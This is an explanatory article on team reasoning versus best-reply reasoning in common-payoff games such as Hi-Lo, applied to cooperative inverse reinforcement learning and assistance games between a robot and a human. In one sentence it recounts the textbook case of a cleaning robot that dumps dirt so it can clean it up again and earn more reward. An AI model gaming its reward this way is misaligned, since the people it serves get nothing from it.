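# Assistance games and team reasoning: is the robot a team member or a maximiser of human reward?

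## Two ways to reason about a shared payoff

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several people choose. Most of its famous problems involve a conflict of interest, but in a *common-payoff game* every player receives the same payoff from each outcome, so they all want the same thing. AI safety researchers use one kind of common-payoff game, the assistance game, to model a robot that serves a human whose goals it does not fully know. Despite wanting the same thing, the players in a common-payoff game may lack a good argument for the actions that would achieve it. Economists and philosophers have argued over this puzzle since the 1960s, and it applies to assistance games too.

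In standard game theory, each player asks "What should I do, given what I expect the other player to do?" This is called *best-reply reasoning*. Some theorists hold that players can also ask "What should we do?", work out the best combination of actions for the group, and then each do their own part in it. They call this *team reasoning*. A robot in an assistance game might be an individual that maximises its estimate of the human's reward, or it might be a member of a team with the human. The difference affects when it should defer to the human and accept correction. A very small game is enough to distinguish the two ways of reasoning.

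### The Hi-Lo game

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff for each player from every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player wants an outcome, all things considered, including any concern the player has for other people.

In the *Hi-Lo game* two players choose between Hi and Lo, separately and without talking. If both choose Hi, each receives 4. If both choose Lo, each receives 3. If their choices differ, both receive 0. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell:

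| | Player 2 chooses Hi | Player 2 chooses Lo |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses Hi** | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses Lo** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

In *Team reasoning* (2017), the psychologist Andrew Colman and the philosopher Natalie Gold review research on such games and repeat a story with the same structure. Two neighbours enter a burning building from different sides. Two children are in one room and a third is in another. Each neighbour has time to reach only one room, and a rescue works only if both go to the same one. The payoffs are 2 and 1 instead of 4 and 3, which doesn't affect the argument.

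A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of actions in which each player's action is a best reply to the other's, so that nobody gains by switching alone. Both choosing Hi is an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone drops from 4 to 0. Both choosing Lo is an equilibrium too, because a player who switches alone drops from 3 to 0. (In a third equilibrium each player randomises and picks Hi with probability 3/7. It is worth only 12/7 to each, about 1.7, and can be left aside.)

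### Why best replies do not lead to Hi

Almost everyone who looks at the table thinks Hi is the rational choice, but it is hard to derive this from the standard assumptions. These are that each player maximises expected payoff given their beliefs, and that the payoffs and the players' rationality are *common knowledge*, meaning that both players know them, both know that both know them, and so on. Player 1 might try to reason as follows.

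1. Let p be the probability that Player 2 chooses Hi. Then Hi has an expected payoff of 4p for Player 1, and Lo has an expected payoff of 3(1 − p). Hi is better if p is above 3/7.
2. To find p, Player 1 has to predict Player 2. Player 2 is rational, and so will choose Hi if Player 2 puts the probability of Player 1's choosing Hi above 3/7.
3. To find that probability, Player 1 has to work out how Player 2 predicts Player 1. But Player 1's choice depends on p, the number that Player 1 set out to find.

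The argument is circular and does not determine p. If Player 1 starts by believing that Player 2 will choose Hi, every step confirms that belief, and the same holds for Lo. The extra unit of payoff only means that a player needs a little less confidence to choose Hi than to choose Lo. Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, conclude that no valid sequence of steps leads perfectly rational players to Hi. Both players prefer matching on Hi, and it seems that they should choose Hi because of this preference, but "that 'because' has no standing in the formal theory".

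*Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (Gold and Colman, 2018) reviews the best known of several initially promising repairs. One is that Player 1, knowing nothing about Player 2's choice, should treat Hi and Lo as equally likely. Hi then has an expected payoff of 2 and Lo 1.5, so Player 1 chooses Hi. But Player 2 can follow the same reasoning, foresee this, and choose Hi too. The probability that Player 2 chooses Hi is therefore 1, not the one half that the argument assumed. This refutation depends on common knowledge of rationality. Real people may still reason this way, and some of the experiments described later suggest that they do.

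Another repair appeals to salience. Matching on Hi stands out because it is the only outcome with a payoff of 4, and people are good at coordinating on whatever stands out. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objected that a combination's standing out gives a player no reason to do their part unless they have reason to expect the other player to do theirs, which is the original problem. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten added an axiom that rational players choose the equilibrium that is best for everyone, if there is one. They regarded it as a stopgap, and Harsanyi later gave it up.

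### How team reasoning selects Hi

Team reasoning starts from combinations of actions. Gold and Sugden set it out as an argument with explicit premises, which a member of a group can work through alone. The function U measures how well the group does, and a *profile* lists one action for each member.

1. I am a member of the group S.
2. It is common knowledge in S that each member identifies with S.
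3. It is common knowledge in S that each member wants U to be as large as possible.
4. It is common knowledge in S that the profile A, and no other, makes U as large as possible.

The conclusion is that I should choose my part of A. In this argument, *identifying* with a group means thinking of it as a single agent with a single objective.

In Hi-Lo the group is the pair of players, and since their payoffs are always equal, U can be that common payoff. U is 4 if both choose Hi, 3 if both choose Lo, and 0 otherwise. The profile A is therefore (Hi, Hi), and each player concludes "I should choose Hi". This conclusion is unconditional and doesn't require the probability p, whereas best-reply reasoning leads only to the conditional "choose Hi if you expect Hi".

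The argument still depends on its premises. If matching on Lo also gave a payoff of 4, no profile would be uniquely best, so premise 4 would be false and the argument would not determine which action to choose. Premise 2 matters even more, because a player who doubts whether the other identifies with the pair cannot use the argument at all. Some of the uncertainty that blocked best-reply reasoning therefore remains in a different form. Player 1 no longer has to guess which action Player 2 will choose, but does have to know how Player 2 sees the situation.

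Gold and Sugden also point out that S may contain only one person. Premise 2 then means that this person regards themselves as an agent, and the argument becomes ordinary individual choice. On this view, standard game theory is the special case of team reasoning in which every team has one member.

### Changing the payoffs or changing the agent

Team reasoning differs from unselfishness, because keeping the individual as the agent and adding concern for the partner leaves the payoffs in this game unchanged. Gold and Colman show this with a formula that gives weight λ to a player's own payoff and 1 − λ to the other's. When both choose Hi, the adjusted payoff is 4λ + 4(1 − λ), which is 4 whatever λ is. When both choose Lo it is 3, and when they differ it is 0. Complete altruists therefore face the same payoffs as complete egoists, and their reasoning is circular in the same way.

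Gold and Sugden reach the same result from a game that does contain a conflict of interest. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In their example, mutual cooperation pays each player 8 and mutual defection pays each 6, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 10 and leaves the cooperator with 0. If both players care only about the average of the two payoffs, mutual cooperation is worth 8 to each, mutual defection 6, and a mismatch 5. Defecting is then no longer better whatever the other does. The shared goal removes the conflict but leaves a version of Hi-Lo, with two equilibria that players cannot choose between by best-reply reasoning. Gold and Sugden call the missing step an *agency transformation*, a change in who the reasoning is for, as opposed to a *payoff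 transformation*.

Duijf (2021), in *Cooperation, fairness and team reasoning*, argues, against the consensus among team-reasoning theorists, that team reasoning can be seen as a particular type of payoff transformation, in which people care about the group actions they take part in. In a narrow sense, some transformation of this kind must exist. If both players get 1 when they both choose Hi and 0 otherwise, choosing Hi can never do worse than choosing Lo. But the same method can reproduce any theory's prediction about any game, by giving the players a positive payoff only for the predicted profile. It also discards the fact that both players in Hi-Lo would rather match on Lo than mismatch. There may be good reason to replace sums of money with payoffs closer to what the players want. But if the original payoffs already represent everything the players want, a transformed table describes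 different players in a different game and leaves the original question open.

### I-mode, pro-group I-mode and we-mode

Philosophers who study collective intentions, the intentions of people who act together, make a similar distinction between attitudes, using Raimo Tuomela's terms. A person in the *I-mode* acts as an individual for private reasons. A person in the *pro-group I-mode* also reasons as an individual, but has adopted the group's goal. A person in the *we-mode* reasons and acts from the group's point of view, for the group's reasons.

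In Hi-Lo, players in the I-mode each want a payoff of 4 for themselves. Players in the pro-group I-mode each want the pair to do as well as possible, and then ask what the other will do. As the calculation with λ showed, this gives them no more reason to choose Hi than I-mode players have. Only players in the we-mode have an argument for Hi, at least if the we-mode includes team reasoning (Tuomela's own criteria for the we-mode require more than that). Pro-group I-mode and we-mode players can therefore have the same goal, and be equally devoted to it, but differ in what they can work out.

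*Team Reasoning and Collective Intentionality* places this contrast in a wider dispute about where the "we" belongs in an intention. Michael Bratman puts it in the content, so that each of us intends that *we* paint the house, by way of plans that fit together. Tuomela and John Searle put it in the way a person holds the intention. Tuomela suspected that people who fitted Bratman's analysis would be at best what Michael Bacharach called "team benefactors", individuals who want good things for the team. *Team Reasoning and Collective Intentionality* finds that verdict plausible.

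Gold and Sugden raise a related difficulty for an early analysis by Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller. On that analysis, roughly, I have a *we-intention* to perform a joint action if I intend to do my part, believe that you will do yours, believe that you believe that I will do mine, and so on. But these conditions seem to hold in any Nash equilibrium that the players expect. Suppose two people quarrel over some resource, and both know that the first always demands all of it and the second always backs down. Each does what the other expects, but nobody would say they are acting together. Gold and Sugden think such an analysis leaves out the reasoning that led the players to their intentions. By the same test, two players who both choose Lo because each expects the other to have coordinated without reasoning as a team.

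### Sugden's and Bacharach's accounts

The two most developed theories of team reasoning are those of the economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach. The theories agree on Hi-Lo when each player knows that both identify with the pair. *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation* (Gold 2014) gives the fullest comparison of the two theories when that knowledge is missing.

In Bacharach's account, a person can identify with a group even if some of its members do not. Those who identify with it act together for the good of the whole group. If I see the two of us as one agent and you do not, I still act for the good of both of us. In Sugden's account, I can think of myself as a member of a team only if I have some confidence that the others think of themselves as members too.

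This leads to opposite views about *assurance*, a reason to believe that the others will do their part. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, mutual cooperation might give each player 3 and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If the team's payoff is the sum, one cooperator and one defector produce 5, and two defectors produce 2. A team reasoner of Bacharach's kind who adds payoffs in this way will therefore cooperate even when certain that the other will defect, and will get 0. (Bacharach's theory also covers cases where the other player is only probably a team reasoner.) Sugden thinks that team reasoning should never leave a person worse off in this way. A team reasoner of Sugden's kind acts only if they have reason to believe that the others identify with the group, accept its objective, and reason in the same manner. Gold and Sugden compare this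 to a treaty that takes effect once enough countries have ratified it. Each country is committed from the day it signs, but does not have to act until the treaty takes effect.

In a common-payoff game, neither player can exploit the other, since every outcome gives both the same payoff. The disagreement about assurance still applies, because if one player chooses Hi and the other chooses Lo, both get 0.

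Bacharach gave a psychological account of how a person comes to take the team's point of view. People think about a situation through a *frame*, a set of concepts, and they can team reason only if "we" is among those concepts. Bacharach proposed that some games tend to bring the "we" frame to mind, especially games with an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than some other outcome, as matching on Lo is worse than matching on Hi. The Prisoner's Dilemma does so less reliably, because a player may instead notice the chance of a double-cross. Bacharach compared the Prisoner's Dilemma to the drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit, without deciding which they see first.

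Gold points out that Sugden's theory also has a framing step, but a decision follows it. Someone who sees a problem as one for the team still has to decide whether to endorse team reasoning, even if they are sure that the others will play their part. That assurance may come from a public commitment or from experience, as when people in a town have always given directions to strangers who ask.

In papers of 2011 and 2015, Sugden counts a convention as a team-reasoning solution if it gives every player more than they could guarantee alone, even if a better convention is available. In Hi-Lo, matching on Lo passes this test, because neither Hi nor Lo guarantees a player anything above 0. Gold and Colman therefore set this later theory aside when they discuss how players reach the best outcome. Anyone arguing that team reasoning selects only Hi has to rely on Bacharach or on Sugden's papers of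 1993 and 2003.

### Whether an individual has reason to join

Knowing what a team member should do still leaves open why anybody should become one. The philosopher Susan Hurley thought that a theory of rational choice should settle this too, by asking which of the possible units of agency there should be. Hurley argued that an individual can recognise that a group they belong to can bring about results they prefer to anything they could bring about alone. In Hi-Lo, the pair can secure 4 for each player, while a single player can secure nothing.

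Browne disagrees. *Why Should We Team Reason?* (2018) argues that Hurley does not close the gap between the reasons individuals have and the reasons team members have, because Hurley never shows that joining a team is necessary to gain the advantages of coordination. In Hi-Lo, for example, a player who expects the partner to choose Hi, perhaps because the partner has chosen it the last ten times, does best by choosing Hi, and receives 4 without any thought of a team. The player needs only a well-founded expectation, which can come from many sources.

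Gold and Colman concede most of this. They see large and "probably insuperable" problems with proving that instrumental rationality, the choice of good means to given ends, requires people to identify with a group. Someone would have to carry out the proof, and anyone who asks "Should I think as an individual or as a group?" is already thinking as an individual. One could evaluate the options from no particular point of view, as a utilitarian does, but that would make the argument a moral one, which a person who doesn't already have moral ends may reject.

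They reply that the individual's privileged place is also unproven. Strictly, the one who chooses is a person at a particular moment, and the same person may have different preferences tomorrow. Yet most of us think it sensible to act for the whole person over time, not just for the present self. If a person at one moment can act for something larger than their present self, the fact that individuals make choices cannot show that they must always act for themselves.

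Bacharach and Sugden would not accept Hurley's question as she put it. Bacharach holds that people do not choose their frames, so there is no choice to justify. Sugden holds that people do choose whether to team reason, but that instrumental rationality cannot assess this choice, because there is no standard of success until it is settled whose success is at issue.

These replies defend a weaker claim than the one that made team reasoning attractive, which was that rational players of Hi-Lo must choose Hi. The theory shows only that they should choose Hi if they identify with the pair and each knows that the other does. Best-reply reasoning also supports Hi only conditionally, since a player should choose Hi if they expect the other to choose Hi. Team reasoning has the advantage that its condition does not mention the action it is meant to justify.

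### Whether people do reason as a team

People have little trouble with Hi-Lo. Gold and Sugden report an experiment in which Nicholas Bardsley had 56 Dutch students play two Hi-Lo games for money. The better match paid ten times as much as the worse one in the first game, but the ratio was only 10 to 9 in the other. In each game, 54 of the 56 students (96%) chose the action with the higher payoff.

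This is strong evidence against any theory on which Hi and Lo are equally good choices, but weak evidence for team reasoning, since other theories predict the same behaviour. The main rival is *cognitive hierarchy theory*, which assumes that people think only a few steps ahead. In a simple version, "Level-1" players assume that their partners choose at random. With the payoffs used here, Hi then has an expected payoff of 2 and Lo 1.5, so they choose Hi. "Level-2" players assume that their partners are Level-1 players, so they expect Hi and choose it too. This is the earlier argument from equal probabilities, but used to describe how people think rather than to prove what is rational.

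Experimenters have therefore looked for games in which the theories predict different choices. Colman and Gold describe the first published attempt, by Colman, Briony Pulford and Jo Rose in 2008. It used five games with three actions for each player. Each game had exactly one Nash equilibrium and a different outcome that was better for both players than any other. In all five, most players chose the action that belonged to the jointly best outcome rather than the equilibrium action, though Colman and Gold note that theories other than team reasoning could also explain the result.

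Experiments that test team reasoning against other theories have had mixed results. Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, ran two experiments comparing it with cognitive hierarchy theory. One strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. The researchers concluded, partly from questionnaires, that the way people reason depends on the context of the decision. In 2014 Colman, Pulford and Catherine Lawrence used games with three or four actions in which no outcome was best for both players, so that each theory predicted different choices. Level-1 reasoning, in which a player chooses the best reply to a partner assumed to choose at random, predicted the choices best, above all in the larger games, but team reasoning had some success in games of both sizes. Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal points revisited*, by contrast, obtained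 results that did not fit level-1 reasoning.

There is also some evidence about what leads people to take the team's point of view. Graf Lambsdorff, Giamattei and colleagues (2018), in *Team reasoning*, studied the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to cooperate, which keeps the game going, or to defect, which ends it. They compared an ordinary version with one that made a joint goal easier to identify and another that presented the players as two footballers trying to score together. Both changes increased cooperation, and the researchers obtained similar evidence in a beer garden during the 2014 World Cup. These results fit Bacharach's view that features of a situation can prompt people to think as "we". But an obvious joint goal may also make each player more confident that the other will cooperate, which would increase cooperation among best-reply reasoners too.

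## What an assistance game tells the robot to maximise

Both players of Hi-Lo know the payoffs, whereas in an assistance game only the human knows which outcomes are good. The robot receives the same payoff as the human but has to work out from the human's behaviour which outcomes produce a high one.

Robots are designed this way because people are bad at writing down what they want. In a textbook example, a vacuum-cleaning robot that earns reward each time it cleans up dirt maximises its reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) repeat this example in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and propose a robot that starts out uncertain about the reward function. Their game, CIRL, is the standard definition of an assistance game.

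### The elements of the game

A CIRL game is a *Markov game*. It runs over a series of time steps, and what happens next depends only on the current state of the world and the players' current actions. The definition has eight elements, shown here with a household robot that makes drinks.

| Element | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | Where the human, the robot and the mugs are, and what each mug contains |
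| Aᴴ | The human's possible actions | Walk to the kitchen, put out a mug |
| Aᴿ | The robot's possible actions | Fetch milk, start the coffee machine |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | Starting the machine fills the mug 95% of the time |
| Θ | The possible values of the reward parameter θ | How strongly the human might prefer coffee to tea |
| R | The reward function, which gives a number for each state, pair of actions and value of θ | A high number when a coffee lover has coffee |
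| P₀ | The prior probability of each starting state and value of θ | A 70% chance that the human prefers coffee |
| γ | The discount factor, between 0 and 1, which gives later rewards less weight | If γ is 0.9, a drink two steps from now counts 0.81 times as much as a drink now |

Before play begins, a starting state and a value of θ are drawn from P₀. The human sees both, and the robot sees only the state. At each step, the two players observe the current state, choose their actions, and then see what the other chose. Both receive the reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), and the world moves to a new state. θ stays the same throughout.

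Both players know the prior, but only the human knows θ. The human also observes everything the robot observes, so a human who knows how the robot interprets actions can calculate what the robot believes about θ at any moment. Both players "receive" the reward in the sense that it measures how well they do, but the robot cannot use it to infer θ, because the robot's choices can depend only on the states and actions it has seen.

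A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. The human's policy takes θ and the history of play and returns an action, while the robot's policy takes the history alone. A policy pair has the value

E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ) ],

which is the total discounted reward that the pair can expect, averaged over the starting states, the values of θ and the chance events along the way. The *optimal joint policy* is the pair with the highest value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe it as the best that the two players can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human sees θ.

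In one later version, from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), the human acts first at each step and the robot sees that action before choosing its own. The paper calls the pair of policies a "team strategy", but the pair maximises the same kind of sum.

### Adopting, serving and sharing a reward

CIRL takes its name from *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), a family of methods that infer from someone's behaviour what reward function they are maximising. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two flaws in the simple plan of building a helpful robot that uses IRL to learn the human's reward function and then acts on it.

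One flaw in standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is that the robot adopts the human's reward function as its own. For example, a robot can learn from people's morning behaviour that they want coffee, "but we don't want the robot to want coffee!" *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* instead gives the robot the fixed objective of maximising reward for the human. Learning more about θ, the parameters of the human's reward function, makes the robot better at pursuing this objective without changing it.

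The reward function R describes states of the world, including who has the coffee, and R is high when the human has it. A robot that maximises R tries to get the human coffee, whereas a robot that *adopts* the human's reward puts itself in the human's place and values having coffee itself. If only one cup is left, the second robot competes with the human for it, so they are no longer playing a common-payoff game.

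Ruling out this design leaves two others. A robot can *serve* the human's reward by choosing its best reply to what it expects the human to do, or *share* the reward as a team's goal and do its part in the best joint plan.

Suppose the human has to put a mug under one of two coffee machines at the same moment as the robot switches one on. As in Hi-Lo, coffee from the kitchen machine is worth 4 to the human, coffee from the hall machine is worth 3, and a mismatch is worth 0. The serving robot therefore has no way to settle which machine to expect the human to choose. The sharing robot switches on the kitchen machine if it has reason to think the human is reasoning in the same way. Both robots may already be certain about θ, so learning more about what the human wants would not help the serving robot.

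The adopting robot is in the I-mode, with a private desire for coffee. The serving robot corresponds to the pro-group I-mode, and the sharing robot to the we-mode, or at least to the team reasoning in it. The payoffs in a CIRL game rule out the adopting robot, but they are the same for the other two.

The original paper's language fits both of the remaining designs. The fixed objective of maximising reward for the human describes a servant. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also want value alignment, the problem of giving a machine the right objective, to be a cooperative process, and they evaluate the two policies as a pair. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) explicitly distinguishes what is optimal for the robot in isolation, which is the best reply to a given human policy, from the best performance of the "human–robot team".

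Economists have studied a similar relationship between a *principal*, such as an employer, and an *agent*, such as an employee who acts on the employer's behalf. Employees have desires of their own, so the employer has to design incentives. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues hold that with a machine the only problem is missing information, because anyone who could write down the correct reward function could program it in. But as the coffee machines show, a serving robot that knows the correct reward function may still fail to coordinate with the human.

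### The human as environment or as player

The other flaw in the simple plan is that IRL assumes the human performs the task efficiently, as if nobody were learning from it. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach somebody else to make it. A good teacher might explain the steps, show the robot where the spare coffee is, and point out what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long. The robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or make some bad coffee under supervision. A model can explain this behaviour only if it allows the human to choose to teach.

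In an earlier model, the human does not have this choice. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) defines a *hidden-goal Markov decision process*, a decision problem over time in which the assistant is the only decision-maker. The person being helped picks a goal, such as a dish to cook or a computer folder to open. The assistant sees the state of the world and the person's actions but not the goal, and the two take turns to act. Fern and colleagues say that the assistant and the person share an objective, and they count all rewards from the person's perspective. Their model matches CIRL in this respect.

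Fern and colleagues, by contrast, make the person's policy part of the problem description. This policy gives the probability of each action for each state and goal, and it "need not be optimal in any sense". Only the assistant chooses a policy, and it has to predict the person's actions as it would any other part of its environment.

If the human's policy is fixed in advance, the human cannot change their behaviour in response to the robot's learning. Some of their actions may be informative, but only by chance. Fern and colleagues prove that their problem is computationally hard by constructing a case in which the person acts at random, revealing almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. They regard such cases as pathological and go on to study people who are competent at the task on their own. In CIRL, a human who could easily hint at the goal would have a reason to do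 so, because a better-informed robot would help more effectively and increase the human's own reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their treatment of the human as an actor "crucial to modeling the human's incentive to *teach*".

Fern's assistant can only serve the human, because the human's part of every joint plan is already fixed. CIRL leaves both parts open, so we can at least ask which joint plan is best.

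A designer can close it again by choosing a human policy and computing the robot's best reply. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) does this in the most ambitious application so far. It defines an assistance game as a two-player game, crediting both Fern and CIRL for the idea, but then trains an assistant against a fixed model of human behaviour. The assistant helps to build houses in Minecraft without knowing which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans to follow.

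A human model trained to imitate people completed about 71% of a house alone and 80% with the assistant. The number of blocks it had to place or break fell from 200 to 158. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. A robot can therefore be a good assistant without choosing a joint plan. These results don't show how much more the pair could have achieved if the human had also adapted to the robot.

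### Teaching with paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small game to show that a human who takes the robot into account should act differently from one who does not. A human and a robot each take one turn making office supplies. The human goes first and can make two staples, one staple and one paperclip, or two paperclips. The robot watches, then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human knows θ, while the robot initially treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

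Suppose the robot assumes *demonstration by expert*, meaning that the human simply maximises the reward from their own action.

1. An expert makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. The expert makes one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5.
2. The reward is linear in θ, so the robot does best by acting as if θ were equal to the average of the values it still considers possible.
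3. After seeing two staples, the robot believes that θ is somewhere between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. Making 90 staples is then worth 90 × 0.75 = 67.5, compared with 50 for making 50 of each, so it makes 90 staples. By the same reasoning it answers two paperclips with 90 paperclips.
4. After seeing one of each, the robot concludes that θ is 0.5. Making 50 of each is worth 50, and making 90 of either item is worth 45, so it makes 50 of each.

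Now suppose that θ is 0.49, so the human likes staples slightly more than paperclips. An expert makes two staples, which are worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02. The robot responds with 90 staples, worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If the human makes one of each instead, that is worth 0.49 + 0.51 = 1. The robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50, for a total of 51. By making one of each, the human loses 0.02 in the first round but gains 4.1 in the second.

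The same calculation gives the best action for every value of θ. A human who knows how the robot will respond is in effect choosing between 92 staples, 51 of each, and 92 paperclips. These are worth 92(1 − θ), 51 and 92θ. Making one of each is at least as good as making two staples when

51 ≥ 92(1 − θ), that is, when θ ≥ 41/92 ≈ 0.446,

and at least as good as making two paperclips when

51 ≥ 92θ, that is, when θ ≤ 51/92 ≈ 0.554.

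The human should therefore make one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, whereas the expert does so at a single point. If the robot learns that the human follows this rule, its responses stay the same. When it sees two staples, it can now infer that θ is below 41/92 (about 0.446), which makes 90 staples an even better choice. After one of each, the average value of θ is still 0.5. Each policy is then a best reply to the other. The expert's policy is not part of such a pair, because a human can do better by departing from it when the robot expects an expert.

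Teaching earns only slightly more than expert behaviour in this game. If θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the expert and the robot earn 69 on average, and the teaching human and the robot earn about 69.27. The size of the gain does not affect the theorem, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues needed only one example in which expert behaviour is suboptimal.

The same numbers also produce a problem like Hi-Lo. Suppose the robot treats one of each as a request for 90 staples, and two staples as a request for 50 of each. A human who expects this does best by making one of each when θ is below about 0.443, two staples from there up to about 0.553, and two paperclips above that. The robot's odd interpretation is then correct, and neither player gains by changing alone. This arrangement earns about 69.03 on average, slightly less than the natural one. Players who start from expert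 behaviour and choose best replies, as in the calculation above, reach the natural arrangement, but if they started in the odd one they would stay there.

### The navigation experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulation of a robot moving on a grid. The reward at each point depended on its distance from several fixed locations, and θ set how good or bad it was to be near each of them. The human steered the robot during the first half of each run while it learned, and the robot moved by itself during the second half. The robot used a standard IRL method to estimate θ and then maximised reward under its estimate.

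The researchers compared two simulated human policies. The expert policy maximised reward during the demonstration. The teaching policy balanced that reward against matching the pattern of behaviour the robot would expect from the true θ. In one example with two areas of high reward, the teacher visited both, while the expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the other.

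The comparison used 500 randomly chosen reward parameters, with 3 or 10 *features*, the quantities weighted by θ. The main measure was *regret*, the reward the robot lost by acting on its estimate of θ instead of the true value.

| Features | Regret after expert demonstration | Regret after teaching | Squared error of the estimate after expert demonstration | Squared error of the estimate after teaching |
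|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.3 | 0.2 | 9.7 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 16.1 | 4.3 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

Teaching removed 98% of the regret with 3 features and 73% with 10. With 10 features, the robot's estimate of θ was still poor, but its behaviour was much better. A robot only needs to know the parts of the reward function that affect what it should do, and a demonstration can concentrate on them.

This is a much larger benefit than in the office-supplies game. But no people took part, so the experiment shows how much a human could gain by teaching, not whether people teach this way. The robot used the same method throughout and made no allowance for deliberate teaching, so all of the improvement came from the human's half of the policy pair.

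### What the robot takes for granted

The robot in a CIRL game is uncertain about θ but certain about nearly everything else. It knows how its actions affect the world, how the reward depends on θ, and how likely each value of θ was at the start. It also assumes that the true θ is in the set Θ and never changes, and that the human knows it.

If Θ leaves out something the human cares about, such as the noise of the coffee grinder, no observation can lead the robot to consider it. Hadfield-Menell examines this problem in a related model where a robot decides whether to follow a human's orders. When the robot's model of the human's preferences omits something that matters, the robot keeps a positive probability of choosing a worse action, however long it learns.

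The robot also needs an assumption about how the human chooses actions, because it cannot learn anything from the human's behaviour without one. Fern's model includes this assumption in the definition of the game, but CIRL does not. In the office-supplies game, a robot that sees the human make two staples infers that θ is below 0.5 if it assumes the human is an expert, and below 0.446 if it assumes the human is a teacher.

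*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* drops another assumption, that the human knows the reward function. In a *bandit* problem, a player repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, and has to learn their average payoffs by trying them. Here, the human sees the reward from each arm, while the robot sees only which arms the human picks. Hadfield-Menell reports that the pair can learn as fast as possible if the human uses the choices purely as a code, but that the result can be arbitrarily bad if the robot decodes them by a different scheme.

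In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) let the human's preference change from round to round and give the players no prior, but the assistant sees the reward it receives. They give efficient learning methods for both players that, over many rounds, earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. They treat coordination as a separate problem from computation, because two players with the same reward still have to learn what each other's actions mean. The guaranteed rate of learning improves if the players agree beforehand on a code that links sequences of human actions to assistant policies.

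These variants still assume that there is a reward function to learn. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, objects that a robot in an assistance game can doubt which reward function the human has, but not whether the human has one. Every value in Θ stands for a complete reward function, so the robot starts with zero probability that the human has none of them, and Bayesian updating can never raise a probability of zero.

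Spizzirri draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's value pluralism to argue that people may lack a reward function. Berlin held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy often have no common measure. A reward function gives every outcome a number, so any two outcomes are either equal or one is better than the other. If Berlin is right, some pairs of outcomes can't be ranked this way, and the θ the robot is trying to learn doesn't exist.

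It would be a mistake for the robot to treat such pairs as equal. Someone may be unable to say whether a career in law or in music would be better for them. If the two were exactly equal, an extra £100 a year in the law job would make law the better choice. Most people in this position would still be undecided, but a robot that had inferred equality would recommend law.

Spizzirri concludes too quickly that Berlin's argument shows the assumption to be false. Philosophers still dispute whether values are incommensurable, and a person with many different values can still compare the options they face. A reward function may also describe what somebody wants from a coffee-making robot even if it cannot describe everything they value. Spizzirri similarly accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for a tool with a limited task and outside monitoring. The objection is stronger against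 a robot that makes decisions across many parts of a person's life, where conflicts between values are harder to avoid.

The objection still applies if the robot is a team member, because team reasoning needs a single best joint plan. If the human's values leave two joint plans unranked, and no third plan is better than both, the robot cannot choose between them by following the instruction to do its part in the best plan or the instruction to maximise the human's reward.

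## Computing both players' policies together

Suppose the human does have a reward function, and one joint plan is better than all the others. Team reasoning tells both players to do their part in that plan, but someone still has to find it. Economists began to study this kind of problem in the 1950s, and control engineers later found a way to solve it by imagining a single decision-maker in place of several. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied the engineers' method to CIRL. The method closely resembles the calculation that a team reasoner makes.

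### Team theory

The economist Jacob Marschak introduced the *team* as a particularly simple form of organisation. His *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955) began a line of work that he continued with Roy Radner. In *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, Radner (2018) defines a team as a number of decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information. Radner places the theory of teams between the theory of individual decisions and the theory of games. Team members have no conflict of interest, but each has to act without knowing everything the others know.

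Arrow (1982), in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, states the general problem. Some facts are unknown at the start, and all team members assign them the same probabilities. Each member then learns some of the facts and makes a decision. The problem is to choose, in advance, a rule for making each member's decision using only what that member learns, so that the rules together give the best expected result. A CIRL game is a team problem in this sense, because the human's rule can use θ and the robot's cannot.

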